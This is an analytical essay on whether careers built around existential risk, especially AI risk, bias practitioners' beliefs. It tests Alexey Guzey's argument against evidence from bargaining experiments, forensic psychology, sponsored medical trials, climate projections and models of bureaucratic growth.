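# Does building a career around existential risk distort the work?

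## Guzey's argument and the background to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2000 a small profession has grown up around these risks, with its own institutes, funders and career advisers, and some critics doubt that anyone can think clearly about a catastrophe while making a living from it. Alexey Guzey puts that doubt most plainly in a short essay, *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, where he asks what happens to someone who has built an entire career around a risk if the risk goes away. "You no longer have a job," he answers. "You no longer have a career." He thinks such people will go on believing in the risk because they have to.

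Guzey is a writer and the founder of New Science, a non-profit that tries to build new institutions for basic science. In *2023 updates* (2023), he told his subscribers that he was handing over its leadership, after several years of work on scientific institutions and a foray into AI. According to his essay *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, he decided in January 2023 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was going to be the last company, and that he had to join it to keep AI from destroying the world. He spent a few months there in the middle of the year, lost interest in the work by September, and was out in October. His list of posts dates the essay to December 2024, about a year after he had left OpenAI and given up that belief. His home page still listed it among his "very notable" pieces in the autumn of 2026. No AI safety researcher seems to have published a reply to the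 essay, though several have answered other critics who make the same argument.

### The field and who pays for it

Not everyone accepts the definition above. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant school in the field thinks of existential risk less as extinction than as the loss of a very large amount of future value. They say this view rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions: roughly, that well-being is what counts, that humans should use technology to move beyond their present form, and that people in the far future matter a great deal. Most people do not share these values. This disagreement matters for Guzey's argument because lost potential is much harder to measure than extinction, so the wider definition gives researchers who have a reason to keep calling something a threat more room to do so.

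Guzey writes mostly about AI. AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Safety researchers try to make models pursue what their developers intend (the field calls this alignment), test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside neural networks and build monitors to catch models that misbehave. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Some companies employ people for both, and the two kinds of research are sometimes hard to tell apart.

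Guzey experienced this himself in 2022. He and the researcher Jacob Buckman wanted to know whether a neural network that had learned to imitate chess players rated 1000, 1100 and 1200 could then play like someone rated 1300. After a few weeks, Guzey recalls, friends in alignment convinced him that this was capabilities research and morally bad, so he dropped out. Buckman finished the project and found that the network could not. Michael Nielsen makes the opposite complaint in *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). He argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities.

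Guzey singles out Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist who has warned about AI for more than twenty years. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI did mathematical research on alignment for most of its history, but it now puts most of its effort into persuading the public and governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Guzey describes Yudkowsky as the biggest advocate of stopping all AI research. This slightly overstates Yudkowsky's position, since he does not object to narrow systems such as those that predict the shapes of proteins.

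Philanthropy funds much of the field outside the companies. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. These donors give because they too think the risks are serious, so a researcher at a small non-profit may depend on funders who share the belief that justifies the researcher's salary.

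Newcomers often enter the field through 80,000 Hours, an advice organisation named after the number of hours in a working life. Its *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* urges readers to shift their careers towards the problem, and the organisation reports having helped more than 1,000 people do so. Its *Topic archive* on existential risk tells readers that this work may matter more than anything else they ever do. Guzey's title contradicts this advice, telling readers they "shouldn't" follow it.

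### The argument step by step

The essay is loose and quick, and Guzey never sets out premises. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone who has built a whole career on one risk loses that career if the risk disappears, or if it turns out never to have been serious.
2. The bigger the risk looks, the better the career goes.
3. People come to believe what their position requires them to believe.
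4. They put all their energy and intelligence into acting on those beliefs.
5. So people with existential-risk careers overestimate the risk, and the overestimate skews their work.

Some people's careers do depend on a threat, but others depend on it less. The director of a single-cause charity has no obvious place to go if the cause disappears, whereas a machine-learning engineer who does safety work at an AI company might only have to change teams. Guzey supports the point by asking whether anyone would care about Yudkowsky if AI risk were not existential, and what Yudkowsky would do with his life. These are fair questions, but Guzey does not answer them.

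Data on salaries, grants and press coverage could test the claim that a bigger threat makes for a better career. Guzey only illustrates it, with a remark about problems that become jobs and examples of movements that need the thing they oppose.

Guzey's argument depends on the claim that "people believe what they must believe", but he cites no study and describes no mechanism to support it. If people can accept news about their own field that would put them out of work, his conclusion fails even if everything else he says about careers is true. His only evidence is a comparison between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in Guzey's telling taught Yudkowsky about AI risk but did not centre his entire career on it, and has since come to think the risks overblown. Bostrom's position has certainly changed. A 2026 paper of his, as Haggstrom reports in *Full speed ahead*, comes out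 mostly in favour of rushing ahead towards superintelligence. But the two men differ in many ways besides their careers, so comparing them cannot establish a general claim about how people form beliefs.

Taken literally, the assertion is also too strong, because people do leave fields they have stopped believing in. Guzey's argument needs only a weaker claim. If people whose livelihood depends on a belief are slower to give it up than they would otherwise be, they will still tend to overestimate the risk when it is actually low.

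There is better evidence for this weaker version in Guzey's own life, but he leaves it out of the essay. In August 2024, in a list of reasons to dismiss his current views, he wrote that he might have talked himself into scepticism about AI because he could not get into one of the companies building it. He was surer of this the next year. *Why I believe in AGI (again)* describes something like a nervous breakdown after OpenAI fired him. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work.) For most of 2024 he barely used ChatGPT and paid attention to AI news only when it said that AGI was not happening. Around October he began to suspect why. He rejoined OpenAI in January 2025, and within months he believed in AGI again. In September 2024 he had laughed along with a post that mocked a model for failing a trivial logic puzzle. When he tried the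 puzzle on a newer model in April 2025, it made the same mistake, then solved the puzzle after he told it to read more carefully, and this looked to him like proof that the model understood.

This is Guzey's own recollection, and other things changed in those months too. The models improved, and he gives some of the credit to a girlfriend who used ChatGPT for about twelve hours a day. Still, it is a first-hand account of beliefs following a position, and it is awkward for the essay because losing a place in AI pushed Guzey towards thinking that there was little to worry about. He published the essay in December 2024, two months after he began to suspect himself and a month before he went back. Anyone who discounts AI safety researchers' views because of their position has to discount Guzey's for the same reason.

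Guzey admits that he feels "weird" writing the essay because its core is "almost metaphysical" for him. He has a deep sense that paying attention to something, for or against, brings more of it into the universe. That idea has little to do with careers, since it would apply equally to an unpaid volunteer who worried about rogue AI and to a salaried researcher. The testable part of the essay is the incentive argument, which discounts a claim because the people making it gain when others believe it. This argument doesn't depend on any view about attention and the universe.

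Guzey also grants that there is "clearly a way in which this argument is stupid". He says that if an asteroid were going to hit Earth in ten years, working on it would be amazing. But he thinks the asteroid case is different because people would deal with it and move on, and nobody would build a career around it.

### Three complaints in one essay

Guzey shifts between three complaints about existential-risk careers: they inflate belief in the threat, they keep anyone from solving it, and they waste talent. A reader can accept any one of these without the others, and each needs different evidence.

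The complaint about inflated belief is a claim about what people believe. Researchers could examine it by comparing people who have such careers with similar people who do not, or by checking old forecasts against what happened.

In his complaint about unsolved problems, Guzey assumes the problem is real and criticizes what people do about it. He imagines a government department that reports every year that it has done a lot about some problem, that the problem is more pressing than before, and that it needs more staff, all without anyone there having to believe anything false. He goes further with AI, repeating a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone else to speed up AGI, because his warnings drew people and money into building it.

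It is hard to make both complaints at full strength. If AI turns out not to be an existential concern, the possibility Guzey raises against Yudkowsky, then there was no catastrophe to prevent, and speeding up AGI did no existential harm. If speeding it up was a disaster, Yudkowsky was right about the danger. The complaints are compatible only if the risk is real but smaller than the professionals think, and their way of working does little to reduce it. Guzey may hold a view like this, but he does not say so.

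Guzey complains that brilliant people are wasting their talent staring into an abyss when they could be curing diseases, doing physics and engineering, or making art. How much they waste depends almost entirely on how large the risk is. If the chance of extinction were one in five, a few thousand clever people would look like far too few. If it were one in a million, Guzey would have a strong case even if all of them were honest about the odds. So the complaint about waste relies on the claim that careers distort belief and adds no support for it.

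### Career effect and selection effect

Suppose that everyone who works on AI risk thinks AI is very dangerous. This could have come about in at least two ways, and Guzey's argument is about only one of them.

Suppose a man takes a job selling burglar alarms because it is the first job he can get. He has no opinion about burglary when he starts, but ten years later he thinks no house on his street is safe. This is a career effect, a change in someone's beliefs or work that comes from having a career that depends on a threat. A colleague applied to the company because burglars broke into her parents' house when she was nine, and she is as frightened now as she was on her first day. A firm full of people like her shows a selection effect, which arises because people who already fear a threat choose to work on it.

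A pollster who called the office would get the same answer from both of them, and could tell them apart only by knowing what each thought before being hired or after leaving. The man's change of mind does not prove distortion, since he may have learned something true about burglary from ten years of customers. Guzey's argument requires that the man changed his mind because he needed the belief.

People who looked into AI risk and weren't worried mostly moved on to other work, so a poll of those who stayed will make the case for worrying look more settled than it is. But this selection effect is not evidence that a salary has distorted anyone's judgement, and paying the same people from another source would not remove it.

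Neither effect has to be the full explanation. In a forum post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (user name bgarfinkel) argues from the premise that the existential-risk community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a risk might reasonably put about a 10% chance on it ending badly by default. If further study brings no clarity, there is little reason to lower that figure, and the worry can persist in people who have nothing to gain from it.

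Guzey's own description of how people enter the field sounds like selection. He writes that talented people "got one-shotted by scary thought experiments" (video-game slang for being defeated by a single hit) in high school and college, built careers on the experience, and "are now stuck". In this account, the fear comes before the job, so the job can sustain the fear but cannot have created it.

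That is how 2023 went for Guzey. He was already convinced when he set out to get a job at OpenAI, after a futurist conference, early access to GPT-4, which made him cry, and a video about an AI system that had learned the wrong goal. That January, he talked with someone who kept making good points against the idea that transformative AI was near, and he resolved never to speak to that person again. In March he read an essay on AI risk by the economist Tyler Cowen and found it "incredibly sensible", but by then he was too deep into trying to get the job for it to change what he did. If careers in the field affect people this way, new recruits and twenty-year veterans could be equally alarmed, and a survey comparing them would find no difference. The effect would appear only when good news arrived, in who changed their mind and how long it took them.

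## How a career could bend belief

Guzey did not have to lie to anyone when he shut out doubts about his plans in 2023. Psychologists would call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, usually without noticing, to reach the conclusion one wants. The argument that careers can distort belief is strongest when it assumes nothing worse than motivated reasoning.

A small bias in how someone reads evidence can change their beliefs considerably over time. Suppose a researcher begins by thinking there is a 10% chance of some catastrophe, or odds of one to nine. Over several years she reads ten new papers, five alarming ones that should each double her odds and five reassuring ones that should each halve them, so she should end up where she started. But she reads the reassuring papers more carefully, because so much depends on them, and sets two aside after finding serious flaws.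 Those flaws are real, but two of the alarming papers have equally serious flaws that she never looked for. She could defend every decision she made, yet her odds are now four to nine, a probability of about 31%.

### Money, status and friends

Money is the most obvious way a career could bend belief. Vaidehi Agarwalla, who is sympathetic to longtermism, was helping people start careers in it when she wrote *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* (2023). She was writing for members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money and working life, and from which much of the existential-risk field recruits. By her account, the jobs pay very well for non-profit work, and junior ones sometimes come within 30% of what a company would offer. Only a handful of funders support this work, and she feared that deferring to them leads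 applicants to take on less useful projects. She quoted a warning from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, that people are "incentivised to believe whatever will help them get funding".

If money influences belief, the effect should be stronger on people with short grants than on people with permanent posts, and strongest when a renewal is near. It should also push researchers towards their funder's view, which may not be the most frightening one. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 80% and applies to a foundation that puts it at 10% has a reason to lower their own estimate. And a researcher who wants a higher salary can look for it at a company that builds AI, as a commenter on Agarwalla's post pointed out.

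The pull would be stronger in a commercial market. A firm that sold risk studies to governments would win bigger contracts when the risk sounded bigger, and no customer could check the firm's estimate against a result if the event had never happened.

Status is harder to measure than pay. Agarwalla thinks the movement's main funders and advice organisations have spent years deliberately raising the prestige of longtermism and AI safety. People who take these jobs meet well-known thinkers and large donors. Some get into shared offices with restricted entry, such as Constellation in Berkeley, where several heads of longtermist organisations work. She adds that heavy spending on a cause can make its impact look bigger than it is.

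The effect of status on someone's beliefs would depend on their audience, since reporters like vivid claims and cautious academics prefer modest ones. The same person's estimate would then rise and fall with the audience, and researchers would crowd into whatever their peers admire. Agarwalla noticed some crowding of this sort in biosecurity training, where members of the movement tend to overlook good outside courses, such as a master's degree in biodefence, and sign up for the movement's own. One commenter offered an explanation more flattering to the movement, that much of the outside work is done without a clear idea of the threat.

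Friends and colleagues can change a person's beliefs without offering anything in return. According to Agarwalla, most organisers of local groups put longtermist causes first, and newcomers look up to them and get their information through them. She also observes that people who agree with the prevailing view face fewer questions than people who don't. This can feed an information cascade, in which each newcomer sensibly copies the people who came before, so the agreement of five hundred worried researchers may reflect the independent judgement of only a dozen. If so, beliefs should cluster by office and city, even among people who have read the same papers, and someone who moves should drift towards the views of the new office.

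### Years, identity and dissent

A researcher who has spent ten years on one hazard may come across a careful analysis showing that another is far worse. If her skills and reputation would carry over, she would do better to switch than to exaggerate the old risk, but if she would have to start again as a junior, finding fault with the analysis is much easier. Resistance to unwelcome findings should therefore grow with seniority and specialisation. A machine-learning engineer whom any software company would hire should find it easier to change her mind than a theorist on the same salary whose work has no other use.

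People who have invested years in this work have a motive to believe that the danger is serious and that their own work helps, but not that the danger is as great as possible. A theorist who has spent fifteen years on one approach to alignment loses about as much on learning that the approach cannot work as on learning that the danger was never real. MIRI doesn't fit this explanation well, since its leaders largely gave up their mathematical method but kept their belief in the danger.

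Identity can make it hard to give up a belief in existential risk, even for people who earn nothing from the field. Someone who believes 80,000 Hours about how much this work matters would lose part of their identity, as well as any job in the field, by concluding that the danger was small. If identity matters much, we should expect volunteers and donors to resist evidence that the risk is low as stubbornly as staff do, and criticism of the group to upset people more than criticism of a risk estimate.

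Cremer and Kemp described a reaction of this kind when they released their critique of the field at the end of 2021. They had shown drafts to more than twenty reviewers, about half of whom they chose as likely sceptics. In their view, the best predictor of a hostile response was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Their impression comes from a small group, and their paper was under attack, but it fits that pattern.

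They wrote mostly about the consequences of disagreeing. The paper went through 28 versions, and they said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Senior scholars told them in private that people who criticised central figures might lose funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources, and some tried to stop publication. Other people privately thanked the pair for saying what they would not dare to write themselves, and a few who agreed asked not to be named.

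Several funders replied under the post. MacAskill offered to help pay for critical work, another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against applicants in funding decisions, and the head of EA Funds, a grantmaking body in the movement, said it was interested in funding critiques. One commenter thought the paper was criticized because it tried to do too much at once and made claims without arguing for them. The commenter also asked whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Cremer and Kemp had written that they did not know whether the fears were warranted.

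So the episode is good evidence that people feared retaliation, but poor evidence that any took place. Fear is still enough to stop someone publishing a paper. If many people feel it, what they say in private should differ from what they publish, and the literature will look more united than the field is, even if every author in it is unbiased. Cremer and Kemp described pressure to conform, which could protect an estimate that is too low just as well as one that is too high, so it doesn't follow that the literature leans towards alarm. They suspected that the leading school's approach might make a catastrophe more likely, and were not arguing that the risks are small.

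### Giving people a side

Insiders can describe these pressures, but they can't easily show that a pressure changed anyone's mind, because people choose their own jobs. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the roles themselves.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. A random draw decided who played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and who played the defendant. Before they bargained in pairs, each student guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same material (it was $30,560). A close guess earned money or marks. Even so, in the 26 pairs who got no further instructions, plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $21,800 higher than defendants'. Nine of these pairs ran out of time without settling, and both sides paid legal fees for the delay.

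The other 23 pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Among them the gap shrank to about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier work the researchers had told people about the bias, but this changed nothing. People expected it in their opponents and thought they themselves were immune. Babcock and colleagues raise the possibility that students in such experiments pick up on what the experimenters want, and the instruction to look for weaknesses was a fairly obvious hint. That could account for some of the improvement in the second group, but it would not explain why the first group disagreed so much.

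People's bias depends on when they learn which side they are on. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe a version of the experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. The idea was that people find it easier to read with a slant than to distort an honest estimate they have already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed this line of work and concluded that the bias does come from evaluating information selectively.

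If someone studied the arguments about AI before looking for a job in the field, the job cannot have slanted that first reading. But a career lasts decades, and most of the evidence about AI will reach them after they start working in it.

Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which the two sides had to say which other districts were comparable to their own. It found similar self-serving views of what was fair. Autor's notes point out that the negotiators may have been answering strategically and were not randomly assigned to a side. The evidence for lawyers is a little better. Stark and Milyavsky, who randomly assigned 468 American law students to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case, cite earlier research in which lawyers and law students tended to make self-serving judgements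 of fairness once they represented a client.

Forensic psychologists, who tell courts how dangerous an offender is, are much closer than role-playing students to professionals with a reputation to protect. Real cases can't settle whether the hiring side sways them, because lawyers seek out experts they expect to help, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Predicting Sexual Crime*. A prosecution expert who tends to rate offenders as dangerous may have had that tendency before being hired. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes the same point about field studies in general, which reveal partiality in experts but not the reason for it.

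Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this selection effect by deceiving their participants. They offered 118 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop in return for some paid consulting. In the end they paid 108 experts, who met a real lawyer and used the same four files to score sex offenders on two standard measures of risk. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and some for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, and the largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means about 80% of the prosecution's experts scored an offender higher than the average defence expert did.

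*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that not everyone showed the bias, and Murrie thinks most people in this line of work try to be objective. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that even honest experts could fail because joining a side makes them feel part of a team, and they then give more weight to evidence that fits the team's position. Murrie told *Pacific Standard* (*Bias in the Court*) that when he sent participants their scores, they saw the bias in others rather than themselves. People in public service thought private practitioners were the ones at risk, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced ones.

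The experts were trained and used well-researched scales, yet their scores shifted after only a meeting with a lawyer and a belief about who was paying. A job in existential risk lasts longer and means more to the person who has it, so it could have a stronger effect. But unlike those experts, a safety researcher often doesn't know which answer would please the funder. A foundation that worries about AI may be glad to hear that a danger has shrunk, because it can then spend the money on something else.

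### Sponsors and favourite treatments

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether people's interests affect their judgement, although nearly all of it is correlational. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, combines 75 papers that compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other backers. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion in its favour. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would have done so. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

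A standard check of methods would not have caught this. Cochrane's reviewers found that the sponsored studies were as careful as the others on most of the usual points, and more careful about blinding (hiding from patients and staff who is getting which treatment). But those checks don't cover many of the sponsors' choices, such as which rival drug to test against. The conclusions of sponsored papers also matched their results less often. This mismatch looks the most like motivated reasoning, because it concerns how researchers interpreted data they already had.

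At least some of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only when it already expects the drug to work, so sponsored trials may start with better drugs. The same explanation could apply to newer figures in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Among 409 trials with industry sponsorship, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and about 80% of those with mixed funding. Favourable results are so common in both groups that the choice of what to test may explain more than the source of funding.

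Psychotherapy trials may be a better guide to Guzey's case, because the interest at stake there is usually a belief. Researchers often test a therapy that they invented, teach or practise, and their attachment to it is called allegiance. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, each pooling many trials, and found a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and how well the favoured therapy did. This is a moderate link, with allegiance accounting for about 7% of the variation. The correlation also depended on whether the people who did each meta-analysis believed in allegiance bias, so research on this bias may itself be biased in the same way.

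Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 trials, comparing those in which an author had a stake in the therapy with trials of the same kind of therapy in which no author did. The odds ratio, a measure of how much better treated patients fared than untreated ones, was 31% higher when an author had a stake (plausible range 3% to 66%). When the author had invented the therapy and had trained or supervised the therapists, the ratio was more than double. There was no clear effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied kind, or in trials where somebody had checked that the therapists delivered the treatment as designed.

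Researchers disagree about whether allegiance to a therapy biases the results. Critics of the bias theory say that people become attached to the therapies that work better, an objection that Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* The burglar-alarm salesman raises the same problem, since he may have learned something true from his customers. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* also urges readers to distinguish a possible confounder from a proven cause. Few people in this debate suspect cheating. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and cites research suggesting that it does less harm when people admit to it. That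 suggestion is hard to reconcile with the bargaining experiments, in which warnings failed.

In AI safety, allegiance need not make researchers more alarmed. The closest equivalent of a favourite therapy is a researcher's own technique for making models safe, or her own test for catching dangerous ones. If she overrates it, as therapists seem to overrate their therapies, she will underestimate the remaining danger. The people allegiance would push towards alarm are those whose main product is warnings about AI.

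### Scientists who seem to understate

Climate science is the closest of these comparisons in subject matter, because it also studies a threat and has faced the same accusation. For decades, sceptics have said that climate scientists exaggerate to win attention and funding. Scientists have made specific projections since the late 1980s, so the claim can be checked. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues did this in *Climate change prediction* (2013) and concluded that any bias was towards understatement, which they called "erring on the side of least drama".

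Their best example is sea level. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years from 1990, in the upper part of the projected range. The panel also erred in the alarming direction, as its first report projected more warming than followed.

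The panel's 2007 report shows how careful people can end up with a low number. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated, but the panel had no reliable method for estimating what might happen next. Instead of offering a rough estimate, it left any future speeding-up of the ice out of its figures and projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists produced estimates of up to two metres. Brysse and colleagues can fairly call the panel's choice cautious, but it is too early to call the projection an underestimate, because nobody will know until much later in the century who was closer.

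Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists play down a threat even when their funding depends on it, because they depend on their reputations and their peers distrust anyone who sounds dramatic. Outsiders can add to this pressure. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said that there would be no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team in 2009 that for many climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in the panel's reports.

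An incentive argument could also be made against this paper, since its authors were defending a community close to their own. On the other hand, a programme funded jointly by the oil company BP and Princeton University supported part of the work, and BP had no obvious interest in hearing that the climate was changing faster than scientists said.

More recent evidence suggests the understatement was smaller. Torbjörn Törnqvist and a colleague compared thirty years of satellite data with projections from the mid-1990s and found the projections remarkably accurate, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The IPCC's most likely figure was 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9, as heise online reports in *Climate change*. The panel underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something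 else by about one. Climate scientists seem to have been roughly right about sea level, if a little low, which counts against the charge that they exaggerate to keep their funding.

### From a client to a catastrophe

Climate scientists work under two conditions that most people who study existential risk do not share. The first is that satellites measure the sea every year, so a scientist who makes a wrong projection is embarrassed within her career. Nobody can check a 10% chance of human extinction like this, because survival would be consistent with the forecast and extinction would leave nobody to evaluate it. The second is that much of the climate profession would still have work if warming turned out to be mild, because the atmosphere would still need studying.

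The direction in which a career bends belief depends partly on whose respect the researcher wants. A university scientist who talks about extinction might look foolish to the department, which is the kind of pressure that Brysse and colleagues describe. A researcher at a small institute, whose friends and funders all expect a catastrophe, might look foolish to them by saying that it won't come. One would therefore expect careers to push beliefs about AI in opposite directions within the same field.

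According to Babcock and colleagues, plaintiffs in the early bargaining experiments guessed almost twice as high as defendants. That was the gap between two opposed sides, so the error on each side was probably smaller. Even if a career in existential risk doubled someone's estimate, a true risk of 5% would look like 10%, and most people would think the problem worth working on at either figure. Guzey's complaint about wasted talent would hold only if the error were much bigger, perhaps a factor of hundreds or thousands, and no study here found anything like that. But the error could be larger when people estimate the chance that AI will end humanity, because they have nothing like the students' 27 pages or the psychologists' scoring manual to limit how far they stray.

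## Government departments and movements against something

Babcock studied individual students and Murrie studied individual psychologists, but Guzey argues mostly from organisations. He compares existential-risk careers with government departments that never finish their work and with movements that need the thing they oppose. Both comparisons are historical claims, and enough departments and movements have started and ended for a reader to check them.

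Guzey starts from a remark he attributes to the technologist Patrick McKenzie, that you should give someone a problem as a project if you want it solved and as a job if you don't. A person with a project wants to finish it and get back to other things, whereas a person with a job loses it by finishing. Guzey's imaginary Department of X has had its ever more pressing problem as a job for 25 years.

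McKenzie himself once ran an organisation that is a good test of the remark. In January 2021 Californians were ringing dozens of pharmacies and clinics to find a Covid vaccine, while the state reported having used only 27% of its doses. McKenzie suggested on Twitter that somebody build a website listing where the vaccine was available. About 70 people joined in on the first night, and they found 24 places with vaccine in their first 125 phone calls. By late May the project, VaccinateCA, had paid staff and was tracking more than 75,000 locations across the United States. According to McKenzie's account, *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022), he had promised candidates at every job interview that doing the job well would quickly put them out of work. He let the staff go at the end of June and closed the service in early August, about 200 days after it began.

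These people's jobs did end, though less neatly than promised. McKenzie's team had meant to carry on until the end of August, when they expected the vaccine to be as easy to find as anything else in American healthcare. Their funders decided in June that the shortage was over and moved promised grants elsewhere. McKenzie thought they were wrong. A sceptic could point out that the people running the project expected the problem to last longer than the people funding it did, as Guzey would predict, although they disagreed over only two months. Many of the team also had employers asking when they would be back, and it is easier to treat a job as a temporary project when another job is waiting.

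### Why a department might grow

The idea that officials multiply regardless of how much work there is is much older than Guzey's essay. C. Northcote Parkinson, a historian at the University of Singapore, named it in an article for *The Economist*. Parkinson (1955), *Parkinson's Law*, uses the Royal Navy as its main example. Between 1914 and 1928, the navy's capital ships in commission fell from 62 to 20, and its officers and men from 146,000 to 100,000. Meanwhile, the number of officials at the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, rose 78%, from 2,000 to 3,569. New technology might explain some of this increase, since the navy now had aircraft and more submarines to look after. But the number of officials and clerks in the dockyards, who dealt with the equipment, rose by only 40%.

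Parkinson's other example is the Colonial Office, which had 372 officials in 1935 and 1,661 in 1954, by which time the empire was shrinking every year. He worked out that both departments grew by a little under 6% a year in peacetime.

He explained the growth with a story about an official called A, who feels overworked, perhaps only because he is getting older. A could resign, but would lose his pension. He could share the work with an equal, but the equal would become a rival for the next promotion. So he asks for two assistants, because one alone would be almost an equal. When the assistants complain of overwork, each gets two assistants too, and seven people now do what A once did alone. They redraft each other's letters and worry about each other's leave. A goes home later than ever, after sending the same reply he would have written by himself.

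The article is partly a joke. It ends with a formula for staff growth that always gives an answer between 5.17% and 6.56%, however much work there is. The staff figures are serious, but Parkinson chose his two departments, and more than half of the Colonial Office's growth came between 1939 and 1947, a period he left out of his calculation. Preparing a colony for independence may also take more paperwork than governing it. He also says that the Admiralty had 8,118 staff in 1935, but doesn't explain whether the number had more than doubled in seven years or he had begun to count different people.

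Parkinson's law doesn't allow for staff numbers to fall, but across the British government as a whole they were falling as Parkinson wrote. A few weeks after his article came out, an MP asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer, R. A. Butler, about it. Butler answered that Newton had a law too, that what goes up must come down, and that the non-industrial civil service had come down by some 50,000 since October 1951 (Hansard, 1955). By October 1957 the reduction was 52,899, and a later Chancellor told the Commons that he believed Parkinson's law "has been repealed" (Hansard, *Civil Service Staff Reductions*, 1958). Ministers like to sound thrifty, but the reduction was large.

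Nobody in Parkinson's story exaggerates a threat. A and his six colleagues could all have accurate views about the German navy. So even if Parkinson was right, his story explains why the Department of X would ask for more staff, but not why it would call X more pressing.

The economist William Niskanen modelled the growth of government departments mathematically in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that a larger budget gives the head of a bureau most of what he wants, such as salary, reputation and power, so the bureau tries to maximise its total budget. That budget has to cover the cost of whatever the bureau promises to produce. The bureau deals with a single sponsor, usually a legislature, which knows what the service is worth to it but not what it costs to provide. The bureau can therefore make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a set amount of service for a set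 budget.

B(Q) is the most the legislature would pay for Q units of the service, and C(Q) is the lowest cost of producing them. The efficient output maximizes B(Q) − C(Q). At that output, one more unit would be worth exactly what it costs. Niskanen's bureau instead maximizes B(Q), provided that B(Q) still covers C(Q). It therefore expands past the efficient output until total value only just covers total cost, or until the legislature wouldn't pay anything for more.

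Suppose a legislature would pay $100,000 for the first patrol of a coastline and about $1,000 less for each one after that, and every patrol costs $60,000. The efficient number is 40, which would cost $2.4 million and be worth about $3.2 million, a gain of $800,000. The bureau instead offers 80 patrols for $4.8 million, or none at all. The legislature accepts because 80 patrols are worth about $4.8 million to it. The 40 extra patrols cost about $800,000 more than they are worth, which cancels the gain. When the value and cost of each additional patrol follow straight lines like these, and the legislature would still pay something for the last patrol, the bureau always produces twice the efficient amount.

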